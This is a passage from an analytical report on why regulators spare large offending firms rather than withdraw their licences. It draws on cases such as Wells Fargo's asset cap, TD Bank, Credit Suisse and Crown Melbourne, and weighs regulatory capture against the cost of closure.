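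His advice would make sense for many companies, but it would leave the largest banks and audit firms almost as protected as before. They could still argue that a conviction would put them out of business, and a prosecutor could not rebut this by citing the 51 survivors. The prosecutor would do better to find out in advance what the licensing authority will do, since the main danger to a licensed firm is losing its licence.

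### Who paid, and how quickly

The people who broke the rules bore only part of the cost in each case.

| | Standard Chartered | BCCI | Arthur Andersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else bore the cost | Shareholders | Depositors and employees | Employees |
| Could customers move? | They did not have to | Not while their money was frozen | Yes, to other audit firms |
| How fast the end came | Settlement 8 days after the order | Closure in a single day | Under six months from indictment to the end of public audits |

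BCCI's customers suffered the most. Britain's deposit insurance then covered only three-quarters of the first £20,000, and people with larger balances had to wait years for the liquidators to recover what they could. Much of this harm came from how the authorities closed BCCI. Moving its deposits to another bank, as the FDIC usually does, could have reduced the harm, but the fraud had already destroyed some of the money beyond recovery.

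Andersen's clients could easily move to rival firms, which made its closure more certain but less harmful to them. In the first weeks of March 2002, at least fifty of them approached a single partner at a rival firm. Many of Andersen's staff probably followed the work to its competitors, so the fall of more than 25,000 in its US workforce overstates how many people ended up unemployed. But when clients can leave within weeks, a regulator or prosecutor may destroy a firm just by starting a case, whatever the eventual decision. Andersen's clients left before the jury reached a verdict, and the Supreme Court took nearly three years to correct the error in the trial.

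## What do regulators do in place of withdrawal?

Regulators that don't want to close a large offender can limit its growth, make it shrink, put an official inside it or repeatedly demand improvements. The results have varied widely. A limit on growth seems to have made Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, repair its controls, but that took more than seven years. A Melbourne casino satisfied its regulator in a little over two years, under an official who could direct its operations. In Switzerland, eleven formal proceedings against Credit Suisse and hundreds of demands for improvement did not prevent its collapse.

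### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how mild and severe sanctions work together is the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for regulation in general in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their example, a regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm keeps failing to comply, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. It moves back down once the firm cooperates. The width of each layer reflects how often the regulator should need that step, from persuasion at the wide base to revocation at the narrow tip.

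Each enforcement step depends on the harsher ones above it. Suppose repairing its controls would cost a firm 100 a year, and the regulator fines it 60 a year for not doing so. If the regulator can do nothing worse, the firm saves money by paying the fine every year. But if refusing also brings a 4 percent chance of losing a licence worth 1,000, refusing costs as much on average as complying, and at any higher chance repairing the controls is cheaper. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect a regulator with a more severe last resort to rely more on persuasion and punish less often, and they warn that persuasion will work less well for a regulator that gives up its most severe powers.

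Firms can gain by stalling, too. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin (1985) in which firms delay complying because they can negotiate easier terms later. Firms no longer benefit from delay if each refusal leads to a heavier sanction or more frequent inspections.

A severe sanction is not much use by itself. Some agencies have no real power except to withdraw a licence, and they often find they can use it only for extraordinary offences. Taking a television station off the air, for example, would strike most people as out of proportion, and its owners know this. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such agencies to juries that refuse to convict rapists when they think the death penalty is too harsh.

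When regulators have only a few sanctions, minor offences go unpunished if every penalty is too harsh for them, and even the heaviest penalty may be too light for the worst offences. Officials may have lacked a suitable penalty in HSBC's 2012 case, because they had few options between a settlement worth about five weeks of the bank's income and a threat to its charter.

The evidence for the theory is only suggestive. Research on 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a broadcasting tribunal whose methods commentators called "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the data can't show whether these agencies got better results than others. An agency may leave a power unused because firms comply or because the agency is too timid to act, and a count of sanctions would look the same in both cases.

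A harsher last resort doesn't always help, either. According to a later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, so responsive regulatory theory can't hold for every kind of social action. Although this finding isn't about licensing, it is a reason to seek evidence from actual regulators.

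Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that their example might not suit banking, where other sanctions may be more appropriate. Regulators can legally revoke a very large bank's licence, but the threat may not be credible. A bank that can rule out revocation is in the same position as a firm whose regulator lacks that power. The regulator therefore needs a severe sanction short of revocation that it is willing to impose. In the United States, the main candidate is the asset cap.

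### Wells Fargo's asset cap

An asset cap forbids a bank to grow beyond a stated size until it has corrected its faults. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and other scandals followed. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered the bank not to exceed its size at the end of 2017, according to its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Four directors were to leave within the year. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans. Some of its top executives had flown to Washington and argued unsuccessfully against the cap. In 2012, by contrast, HSBC's executives had argued there against a guilty plea and received a milder offer.

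Before the cap could be lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside party review the improvements. The review had to satisfy both the Fed's regional bank and its director of supervision, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' note *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*. Senator Elizabeth Warren later got Jerome Powell, by then chair, to promise publicly that the Fed's full board would vote before lifting the cap.

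Almost everyone underestimated the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's size. Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018) reports that the cap was $1.95 trillion and that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in profit that year. More analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them in the months after the order, according to Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*. Executives thought they could finish the work in about a year, and Fed officials didn't expect the cap to last long either.

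The work took so long partly because Wells Fargo kept finding new faults. A manager looking into a customer's complaint opened a closet at one branch and found a pile of unopened deposit bags. The bank had no adequate system for making sure staff dealt with such deposits quickly. It had well over 200,000 employees and about 4,000 locations, and had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps. Executives presented their repairs to panels that scored them out of 100 and sent weak ones back. The work was also delayed because the bank and the Fed needed months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant in the order.

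A narrower restriction on Wells Fargo had worked much faster than the 2018 order. In 2016 the bank twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding it down in an emergency. The Fed banned it from making certain acquisitions and setting up international units, and within months the bank produced a plan that passed. The bank had only one document to fix, whereas the 2018 order covered the management of the whole firm.

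Levitt reports that by early 2025 the cap had cost the bank about $36 billion in missed profits. The estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main competitors and earned its usual margins on the extra business. A bank in the middle of a scandal would probably have grown more slowly, so the true cost may well be lower. But even half of $36 billion would be more than three times the roughly $5 billion the bank paid in penalties and compensation over the accounts. Most of the cost seems to have come late. In 2020, after two and a half years, an estimate reported by Banking Dive was only $4 billion, and the gap with other banks widened once inflation enlarged their balance sheets.

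The Fed could keep the cap in place for so long partly because of how it works. Withdrawing a licence is a drastic step, and the regulator has to accept the damage at once, whereas a cap stays in place until the regulator acts to end it. Each month of delay costs the bank more, which is what Ayres and Braithwaite want from an escalating sanction. The harm to others was also modest for most of the period, presumably because rival banks could take the business that Wells Fargo turned away.

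When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses during the pandemic, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them before reaching the Fed's asset cap. The Fed soon relaxed the cap for these loans, but by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out, the bank had arranged only about $120 million, which infuriated its small-business customers. An asset cap therefore has collateral consequences too, and they are likely to be worst in a crisis, when customers most need their bank to lend. But the Fed was able to relax the cap for one kind of loan, which it could not have done if Wells Fargo had already lost its charter.

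### Did Wells Fargo improve?

The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap on 3 June 2025, after finding that the bank had met all the conditions for its removal (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, following two outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable". His opinion carries some weight because he had little reason to flatter the new administration, having given up the Fed's top supervisory post earlier that year to avoid a clash with it.

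The timing still raises some doubt about why the enforcement actions ended. Wells Fargo has now been released from all 12 that it accumulated in the 2010s, most of them since President Trump's second term began, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. Seven ended within five months in 2025. That same year, the OCC settled cases against three former executives for a total of $150,000, after seeking $18.5 million. Years of repairs may have finished at about the same time, or regulators may have lowered their standards.

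The repairs were also incomplete. In September 2024, more than six years into the cap, the OCC and Wells Fargo signed a formal agreement over weaknesses in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. That agreement was still in force when the Fed ended its own order. The Fed assessed governance and risk management, so there is good evidence that the bank's controls improved, but much less about how often its staff now mistreat customers.

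The Fed's asset cap on Wells Fargo is hard to call forbearance. The Fed imposed it on the parent company and had no power to revoke the charter of the national bank underneath. It is also unclear whether the OCC had grounds to close the bank, since the conduct grounds for appointing a receiver are so narrow. The cap was unusually heavy for a Fed sanction, and other banks seem to fear it. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret asset cap. Her first answer was vague, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5 percent by the time she clearly denied it.

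### TD Bank and the threat of shrinking

When TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, the OCC capped its US retail business at $434 billion in assets, according to Banking Dive. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) is in one way tougher than the terms Wells Fargo faced, because it lets the OCC make TD shrink. If TD misses its deadline for fixing its problems, the OCC may require it to cut its assets by up to 7 percent. TD would have 30 days to submit a plan and 60 days to carry it out once the OCC had accepted it. For each further year of non-compliance, the OCC may demand another cut of up to 7 percent. Five cuts of 7 percent would reduce $434 billion in assets to about $302 billion.

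Before TD pays a dividend, its board must also certify to the OCC that the bank has put enough staff and money into the repairs. The bank needs the OCC's consent to open a branch or enter a new market. In effect, the order is a small enforcement pyramid with its steps set in advance. But the OCC still has a choice at each step, and it may suspend the cap in unusual circumstances, so a bank could hope to avoid the cuts.

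TD cut its US assets by $48 billion without waiting for a penalty, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. The cut was about 11 percent of the capped amount, more than the OCC could have required in its first cut. Disposing of some loans gave the bank room to expand in credit cards, home equity lending and loans to smaller companies. It expected the changes to cause losses of about $1.5 billion and take most of 2026.

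A bank under a cap on total size can still grow in the businesses it values most by shrinking others. In 2018, Wells Fargo planned to reduce corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core business could keep growing. This makes a cap easier for a bank to tolerate, at least for a while, but some of the burden falls on customers whose business the bank no longer wants.

The cap has not been in place long enough to show whether TD's controls will improve. It is also hard to judge whether the OCC acted promptly. The agency found that TD had "repeatedly failed" to correct its handling of highly suspicious transactions, a problem it dated back to at least 2020. But some observers complained that the steps leading up to the cap were undocumented, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*. The cap came late, after a period of leniency, if examiners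 had raised the same fault for years and done nothing more, but they moved quickly if they had only recently discovered it.

The cap is clearly a better sanction than a fine alone, because TD can't just pay and carry on. But the government may still have shown forbearance, since prosecutors had already chosen charges that spared the bank a hearing on its charter.

### Banks too big to manage

An asset cap leaves a bank about as large as it was when it broke the rules, which is a weakness if its size helped cause the violations. Kress (2019) notes in *Solving Banking's "Too Big to Manage" Problem* that politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump have called for the largest financial firms to shrink. Yet the biggest US banks were significantly larger in 2019 than in 2008. Kress argues that some are "too big to manage", meaning they are so large and complex that their executives,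 directors and shareholders can't oversee them effectively.

Kress would have the Fed make a bank sell parts of itself, which the Fed already has the power to do but has never done, according to the University of Michigan's *Solving the problem of ‘too big’ banks*. He prefers this to better-known proposals for breaking up banks, such as restoring the Glass-Steagall Act, which once separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

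Wells Fargo's experience partly supports this argument. Its chief executive and his deputies were repeatedly shocked by how bad things were, and a bank a tenth of the size would have had far fewer procedures to check. But the Fed eventually decided that Wells Fargo had repaired its governance without becoming much smaller, so the bank was not unmanageable at that size. The false accounts also came largely from sales quotas that managers had set, and managers at a small bank could make the same mistake.

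Another advantage of a smaller bank is that closing it does less harm. In the small model earlier, closing the larger firm would do 500 of harm to others, prevent 120 of further harm and be worth 50 as a deterrent. Suppose the regulator splits that firm into equal parts, both kinds of harm shrink in proportion, and closing one part is still worth 50 as a deterrent. The regulator would then close an offending part only if the firm had been split into at least eight.

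Fewer parts might be enough in practice, because rivals can absorb a small bank's customers more easily than a large one's. But shrinking a very large bank by 7 or even 30 percent would probably not make the threat to withdraw its charter believable, so cuts of that size are useful mainly as a punishment.

Forced sales need buyers, and other large banks may be the only firms that can afford the biggest parts. The threat of a forced sale also has the same credibility problem as the threat of revocation, because a bank that has never seen the Fed force a sale may not expect it to start now.

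### Credit Suisse and the limits of supervision

Between 2012 and Credit Suisse's rescue in March 2023, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) conducted 43 preliminary investigations at the bank, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal charges, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. It also brought eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. From 2018 to 2022, it made 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points that required action.

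These measures did not fix Credit Suisse. FINMA (2023) blames the bank's failure on a poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors, which made clients, investors and the markets lose confidence in it. Clients withdrew so much money that by mid-March 2023 the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency. The Swiss government, the central bank and FINMA then pushed through a takeover by UBS.

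FINMA says it needed stronger tools. Swissinfo reports that the regulator says it imposed ever more drastic measures and went to the limits of its legal powers, and that it has asked for the power to fine banks and for stricter capital standards. Thomas Hirschi, the head of its banks division, said that FINMA had intervened "early and resolutely" and that supervisors are not responsible for preventing a bank's collapse. *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (The Swiss Times, 2023) reports that the bank's managers repeatedly resisted FINMA's instructions and even responded with demands for regulatory relief. A legal commentary on cdbf.ch is titled *FINMA's admission of helplessness*.

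A supervisor explaining its own failure has an obvious reason to say that it lacked powers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, which reported at the end of 2024, held the bank's managers responsible for the collapse but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger, according to *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025). An authority that grants a licence can usually withdraw it, so FINMA's "limits" presumably leave out withdrawal, the most severe step.

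The power to fine would have filled one gap in FINMA's pyramid, but it might not have changed much. US authorities took about $2.5 billion from Credit Suisse in 2014, and the scandals continued. The deeper problem seems to be that the managers weren't very afraid of what FINMA would do next, since they answered its instructions by asking for looser rules. The 382 points may therefore be a sign of a weak threat, like the many arrests made by Martynova and colleagues' understaffed police force.

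These substitutes failed most clearly at Credit Suisse, where years of supervision ended in a rescue. This was also forbearance if FINMA could have withdrawn the licence but held back because of the bank's importance, which seems likely given its size. However, FINMA may also have believed for much of the time that its milder measures would work.

After Credit Suisse, a regulator choosing between closure and leniency for another large offender should also count the risk that continuing misconduct will eventually bring the firm down anyway. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised on reforms, Credit Suisse became the first global systemically important bank to face imminent resolution after years of scandals, flawed strategies and poor profits. Leniency over misconduct had gradually turned into a solvency problem. The takeover by UBS then left Switzerland with one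 very large bank instead of two, and that bank's licence would be even harder to withdraw.

### Crown Melbourne's two years on trial

The Australian state of Victoria let a large offender stay open but gave it much less time. In 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, found Crown Melbourne unsuitable to run the city's casino. According to the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission, the casino had been involved in money laundering, tax avoidance and criminal associations, and had seriously harmed vulnerable people. Business News Australia's *Crown Melbourne deemed suitable to run casino* reports that Crown stayed open to protect employees, suppliers and others who had done nothing wrong.

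This was forbearance, and the evidence is clearer than in any of the bank cases. An official inquiry had found the casino operator unfit for its licence, and the stated reason for sparing it was the harm closure would do to others. The reasoning was the same as in the bank cases, although a casino matters to far fewer people than a global bank does.

Crown then came under much stricter supervision than usual. From 1 January 2022 a special manager, Stephen O'Bryan, monitored its reforms and could direct its operations, according to the Office of the Special Manager. After his final report, the regulator had 90 days to decide whether it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown had become suitable to hold the licence and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest (Office of the Special Manager, *Special Manager's Activity Report December 2023*, 2023). One of the five commissioners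 recalled in IMGL Magazine (2025) that they could only answer yes or no.

A regulator normally needs strong grounds to take a licence away, but under this test the commissioners needed strong grounds to leave it in place. This reduced the problem of time inconsistency, because reluctance to act was not enough to justify keeping the casino open.

The regulator also prepared for the possibility that Crown would fail. Its chair, Fran Thorn, said these arrangements made it possible to find Crown unsuitable if the evidence supported that finding. They also meant that, if Crown passed, the commissioners could be sure that fear of disruption had not decided the outcome. The regulator can still use them against any future casino operator. In terms of the small model, the regulator had worked to reduce C, the harm closure would do to others, before making its decision.

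In March 2024 the commissioners said they were clearly satisfied on both points, in the VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024). They had reviewed 4,000 pages of the special manager's reports and the results of inquiries in three states, and they found that Crown had dealt with systemic failures in its risk management. O'Bryan was a little more guarded in the Office of the Special Manager's *Special Manager's Final Report December 2023* (2023), writing that Crown "appears now to understand" its duty to prevent harm.

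Crown's conduct therefore seems to have improved over about 27 months. But a firm has strong reasons to behave well while an official watches it daily and its licence is at stake, so this record is weaker evidence of how Crown will act later. The commissioners shared that concern and planned to use a legal direction to bind Crown to its reform programme after the special manager left in June 2024.

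Forbearance toward Crown was easier to defend than forbearance toward Credit Suisse because it had an end date and a real chance that the firm would lose its licence. The approach would be difficult to copy for a bank, partly because one casino is much easier to watch than 4,000 bank locations. Large depositors also have a strong reason to leave a bank whose charter is openly in doubt, whereas gamblers have little reason to avoid a casino that might close in two years. An asset cap lets a regulator put pressure on a bank for years without giving depositors that reason to leave.

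## Is the leniency due to capture or to the cost of closure?

The cost of closure explains most of the leniency in these cases better than regulatory capture does, but it can't easily explain why officials are also lenient toward individual executives. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a firm can use its influence to exaggerate the harm its closure would do, or to increase that harm.

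### What each explanation predicts

If a regulator spares a firm only because closing it would hurt others, its leniency should be limited to licence withdrawal. It has no reason to avoid imposing a fine the firm can afford, limiting its growth or banning an executive, and it should use these sanctions heavily to make up for being unable to carry out a threat of closure. A captured regulator should be lenient with milder sanctions too, especially where officials have close ties to the industry.

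| | If capture is the cause | If the cost of closure is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Licence withdrawal | Rare | Rare for firms that many others depend on |
| Fines and limits on growth | Light | Heavy |
| Penalties for executives | Light | Heavy |
| Where leniency is greatest | Where officials and firms have close ties | Where closure would hurt the most people |
| What the government does between cases | Leaves closure as harmful as before | Tries to make closure less harmful |

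That a large firm kept its licence is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. The milder sanctions are more informative.

### How an industry might capture its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in a 1971 article, though he didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* explains that he treated regulation as a product that firms buy from politicians with campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party members. Firms particularly want rules that keep out competitors, and they often get their way because each has a lot at stake, while most voters have too little at stake to follow the issue. A threat to a large bank's charter would be an extreme example, since the bank could lose everything, while the benefit of deterring other banks is spread across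 the public.

Stigler's own evidence was limited. He studied state limits on truck weights and the licensing of occupations such as dentistry, and he called his licensing results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese add that states may have licensed the largest occupations first because the public had the most to gain there, not because of capture.

Sam Peltzman later extended capture theory, arguing that a rational regulator seeks support from every group with an interest in the outcome instead of simply giving the industry what it wants. His version is more realistic but harder to test on licence decisions. A bank's employees, depositors and borrowers are among the interested groups, so a politician who cares only about votes may spare the same banks as one who cares only about the public.

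Officials can also side with an industry without getting anything in return, which Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls cultural capture. According to a summary in the online magazine ProMarket, he argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, and that social status has a similar influence. In his account, the financial sector persuaded federal agencies before the financial crisis that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part was telling cultural capture from ordinary ideology. Identifying cultural capture is at least as hard in a licensing case, because an official who believes a bank's warning of disaster may have absorbed the bank's outlook, or the warning may be right.

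The economist Edward Kane argues that sparing large banks is a lasting political bargain rather than a series of emergencies. In his account, large banks, their regulators and the advisers who work between them share assumptions that make leniency seem normal. If he is right, we would expect governments to express regret after each rescue or lenient settlement but do little to avoid the next one.

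### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become increasingly inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected them to. Similarly, HSBC's trip to Washington in 2012 is evidence that the bank tried to influence prosecutors, but not that it corrupted their judgment.

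According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. A critic has to say what the public interest required, and then show that regulators abandoned it at the industry's behest. Showing that firms got their way isn't enough. Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets this standard without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, comes closest, in the early 1970s.

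Under this standard, nobody can prove that a licensing regulator has been captured without first estimating the harm of closure. In the small model earlier, closing the larger firm would leave society 330 worse off. A regulator that lets the firm keep its licence is therefore serving the public interest, as defined in the model, no matter how hard the firm lobbied or how much it welcomes the decision.

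The standard may be too strict in practice, because a regulator can serve the public and still be more lenient than it should be. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, where it does less good than it could. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. A settlement that rightly lets a bank keep its charter but requires too little of its managers could be an example of weak capture.

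### Two examiners, one bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the best evidence on why regulators are lenient. It uses the rotation of federal and state examiners, which Correia and colleagues later used to study bank failures. During the study period, 1996 to 2010, the examiner usually changed every 12 or 18 months on a timetable fixed in advance, so federal examiners can't have systematically arrived when a bank was in worse shape.

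Federal examiners made 62 percent of all bank downgrades, and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse on the five-point scale. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so they were partly undoing their federal colleagues' work. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which probably leaves the most room for judgment.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared states to find out why their examiners were more lenient:

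- **Concern for the local economy.** This had the largest effect. A rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap between federal and state ratings by about 50 percent, and a similar fall in house-price growth widened it by about 20 percent.
- **Lack of skill or money.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient.
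- **Corruption.** The number of officials convicted of corruption in a state had no clear link with leniency, and neither did a ranking of its integrity laws. Lenient states also sent fewer examiners into private finance, which is the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were lenient in return for jobs.

These results favour the cost of closure, but they also expose a weakness in the simple test, under which leniency over a mild measure such as a rating suggests capture. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a bad rating can make closure, or a merger with an out-of-state bank, more likely. A regulator worried about local jobs may therefore give a lenient rating to avoid those outcomes. Leniency with a mild sanction is good evidence of capture only if the sanction doesn't make closure more likely.

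The evidence against capture is weaker than the evidence for local concern. Agarwal and colleagues used the share of examiners who moved into private finance to measure both the examiners' quality and the temptation of a future job. If able examiners are both stricter and more employable, their strictness could hide some leniency by others hoping for a job. They also changed their conclusion, writing in a 2012 draft that capture could explain some of the differences between states but reporting no support for corruption in the 2013 version.

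The effect of a bank's size is harder to interpret. State examiners were about 30 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. A large bank pays more in fees to its state regulator, which is consistent with capture, but it also employs and lends to more people, which is consistent with concern about the cost of closure. It is also harder to understand and can more easily afford to move to another regulator. States with more lenient examiners did attract more new banks. None of the banks studied were systemically important. The study included only banks that began with a rating of 1 or 2, and it left out Federal Reserve members with $10 billion or more in assets.

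### The revolving door

Critics of bank regulators often blame leniency on the "revolving door", the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they oversee. In the simplest version of this theory, an official who hopes for a job at a bank avoids upsetting banks. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tests this idea with 34,064 career histories that current and former employees of US bank regulators had posted on a networking website. The analysis covers 1988 to 2013.

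If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for the private sector when enforcement is harsh. Lucca and colleagues measured harshness by counting serious formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, by each agency in each state and year. They found that more staff left for the private sector when enforcement was harsher. Even more people joined the regulators at such times, and the link with joining was about six times as strong as the link with leaving.

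Lucca and colleagues think this fits a different theory, which they call regulatory schooling. Officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks, so they may have a reason to make rules more complicated or enforce them more strictly. The revolving door could then distort regulation without making it lenient.

The study is a weak test of what happens to the largest banks. About 60 percent of the career histories came from people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, which also sets monetary policy and runs payment systems, so many of them had probably never supervised a bank. A few senior officials decide what happens to a very large bank, and a bargain between one of them and a future employer would barely affect figures for 34,000 people. The number of enforcement actions is also an uncertain measure of strictness, as Martynova and colleagues' model shows. Lucca and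 colleagues warn against treating their results as conclusive.

Evidence from another industry suggests capture. Cohen (1986) found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry they regulated voted more often in its favour during their last year in office. This is a more direct test because it followed the people who made the decisions, although it doesn't concern banks.

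### Testing the explanations on large firms

TD Bank's treatment in 2024 fits the cost-of-closure explanation fairly well. Prosecutors spared it a hearing on its charter, but it still paid large penalties, and an OCC order capped its growth and could force it to shrink. A captured regulator would be unlikely to write such an order. Wells Fargo's asset cap is similar evidence.

The cost of closure explains HSBC's 2012 settlement less well. The bank paid little relative to its income, and it won softer terms on executives' bonuses although the offer was supposed to be "take-it-or-leave-it". Taking away bonuses can't cause a financial panic, so the harm of closing HSBC was not a direct reason to give way on them.

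The cost of closure could have been an indirect reason for the leniency. HSBC had to agree to the settlement, and if it refused, prosecutors would have had to charge the bank or make a better offer. They were worried about charging it, so HSBC could press for changes unrelated to financial stability. A high cost of closure can therefore lead to leniency over small matters without any official being captured. The concession on bonuses was also minor, and much smaller firms negotiate settlements too.

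If bargaining power explains the leniency, a firm should win fewer concessions from a regulator that has a severe sanction short of closure and is willing to use it. That may be why lobbying in Washington worked for HSBC but not for Wells Fargo, though the two banks faced different agencies over different offences.

Leniency towards individuals is the hardest part of the record to explain by the cost of closure, because a bank can survive the loss of a few executives. No HSBC employee faced charges, and the OCC settled its cases against three former Wells Fargo executives for a tiny fraction of what it had sought. Capture could explain this, but so could the difficulty of proving what any one person knew in a large bank, where responsibility is spread widely. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often regulators drop equally strong cases against executives at small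 banks.

Governments' actions between cases give Kane's view mixed support. Twelve years after HSBC's settlement, prosecutors again settled a large bank's case in a way that avoided a hearing on its charter, and the biggest US banks grew substantially between 2008 and 2019. A government that sincerely regretted having to spare large banks might have used that time to make them easier to close. But US regulators did make banks write "living wills", and Melbourne's casino regulator prepared for Crown's possible closure, as we would expect of regulators that wanted closure to be a real option.

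### How influence can raise the cost of closure

A firm may not need to corrupt anyone if it can persuade an honest regulator that closing it would be a disaster. In the small model, the regulator forbears once it believes that closure would do more than 170 of harm to others. A firm whose closure would really do 60 of harm has to convince the regulator that the harm is almost three times as high, while one whose closure would do 150 needs to exaggerate by only about 14 percent. This kind of lobbying is therefore most useful to firms that are already fairly large.

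Forbearance is worth far more to a firm after an offence than before one. A firm that knows in advance that it will keep its licence gains 100 by breaking the rule and expects to pay 75 in fines, so the assurance is worth only 25. Once the regulator has caught the firm, losing its licence would cost it 1,000, while a fine would cost it 150, so persuading the regulator to forbear is worth 850. The regulator is therefore likely to receive the most alarming estimates of the cost of closure once a case is under way, when it has the least time to check them.

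A firm can also make the harm of its closure real, by growing or by getting rid of alternatives. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep competitors out, and well-intentioned rules can have the same effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's point that the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Closing a large bank does more harm when fewer banks are left to take over its customers.

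Capture can create a real cost of closure years later. Suppose a large bank persuades legislators to adopt rules that drive out its smaller rivals, and ten years later it launders money. The regulator lets it keep its licence because its customers have nowhere else to go. The regulator may be honest and even correct, and a study of the decision would find no sign of capture, because the bank used its influence ten years earlier, on legislators.

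### Why the difference matters for remedies

If capture is the main problem, the remedies should change officials' incentives. Stigler thought preaching to regulators was pointless and wanted their rewards not to depend on what they did for the industry. A common proposal is to make officials wait longer before they can work for a bank (US law already makes some of them wait a year). But such rules would not have reduced the harm of closing HSBC, and they could backfire if they deter able recruits. Lucca and colleagues found that officials with advanced degrees already stay about two years less than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that states that invested less in their examiners were more lenient.

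Moving decisions to a more distant regulator could reduce leniency whether it comes from capture or from the cost of closure. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Europe's banking rules should let such a regulator step in at set points, especially in bad times and at larger banks. This should work best for a bank whose closure would mainly hurt one region. A distant regulator is harder to find for a bank like HSBC, because the national authorities most able to act against it are also responsible for preventing a financial crisis.

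If the cost of closure is the main problem, regulators need ways to make closure less harmful, or severe sanctions they are willing to use. Blaming capture instead can lead to the wrong remedy. Carpenter and Moss note that people who allege capture often want to abolish the agency or its rules, even though the agency may still do more good than harm. ProMarket likewise argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

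An independent estimate of the harm closure would cause, made before any offence, would be useful whichever explanation is right. It would make that harm harder to exaggerate and show regulators where customers lack alternatives. US officials seem to have had no such estimate for HSBC.

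## Which features of a licence make withdrawal usable?

A regulator is more likely to withdraw a large firm's licence if it can remove permission for one activity at a time, if the licence expires unless renewed, and if someone else can serve the firm's customers. Automatic triggers help less than they seem to, because the people who control them can avoid setting them off. Uber's London licence illustrates several of these features. The city's transport regulator refused to renew it in 2017 and again in 2019. Uber never had to stop operating, but it changed much of how it ran its business there.

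### Withdrawing part of a licence

In the small model, closing the larger firm does 500 of harm to others, while withdrawal is worth only 170, so the firm keeps its licence. If the regulator could instead withdraw permission only for the activity in which the firm offended, others would lose just 90, because the rest of the business would continue.

| | Whole licence | One activity |
|---|---|---|
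| Harm to others (C) | 500 | 90 |
| Harm prevented (B) plus deterrent value (R) | 120 + 50 = 170 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Regulator's decision | Imposes the fine | Withdraws permission |
| What the firm loses if caught | 150 | 250 |
| Expected penalty | 0.5 × 150 = 75 | 0.5 × 250 = 125 |
| Gain from breaking the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Firm's decision | Breaks the rule | Obeys |

The activity is worth only a quarter as much to the firm as the whole licence, but the threat to withdraw permission for it deters the firm because the regulator would carry out that threat.

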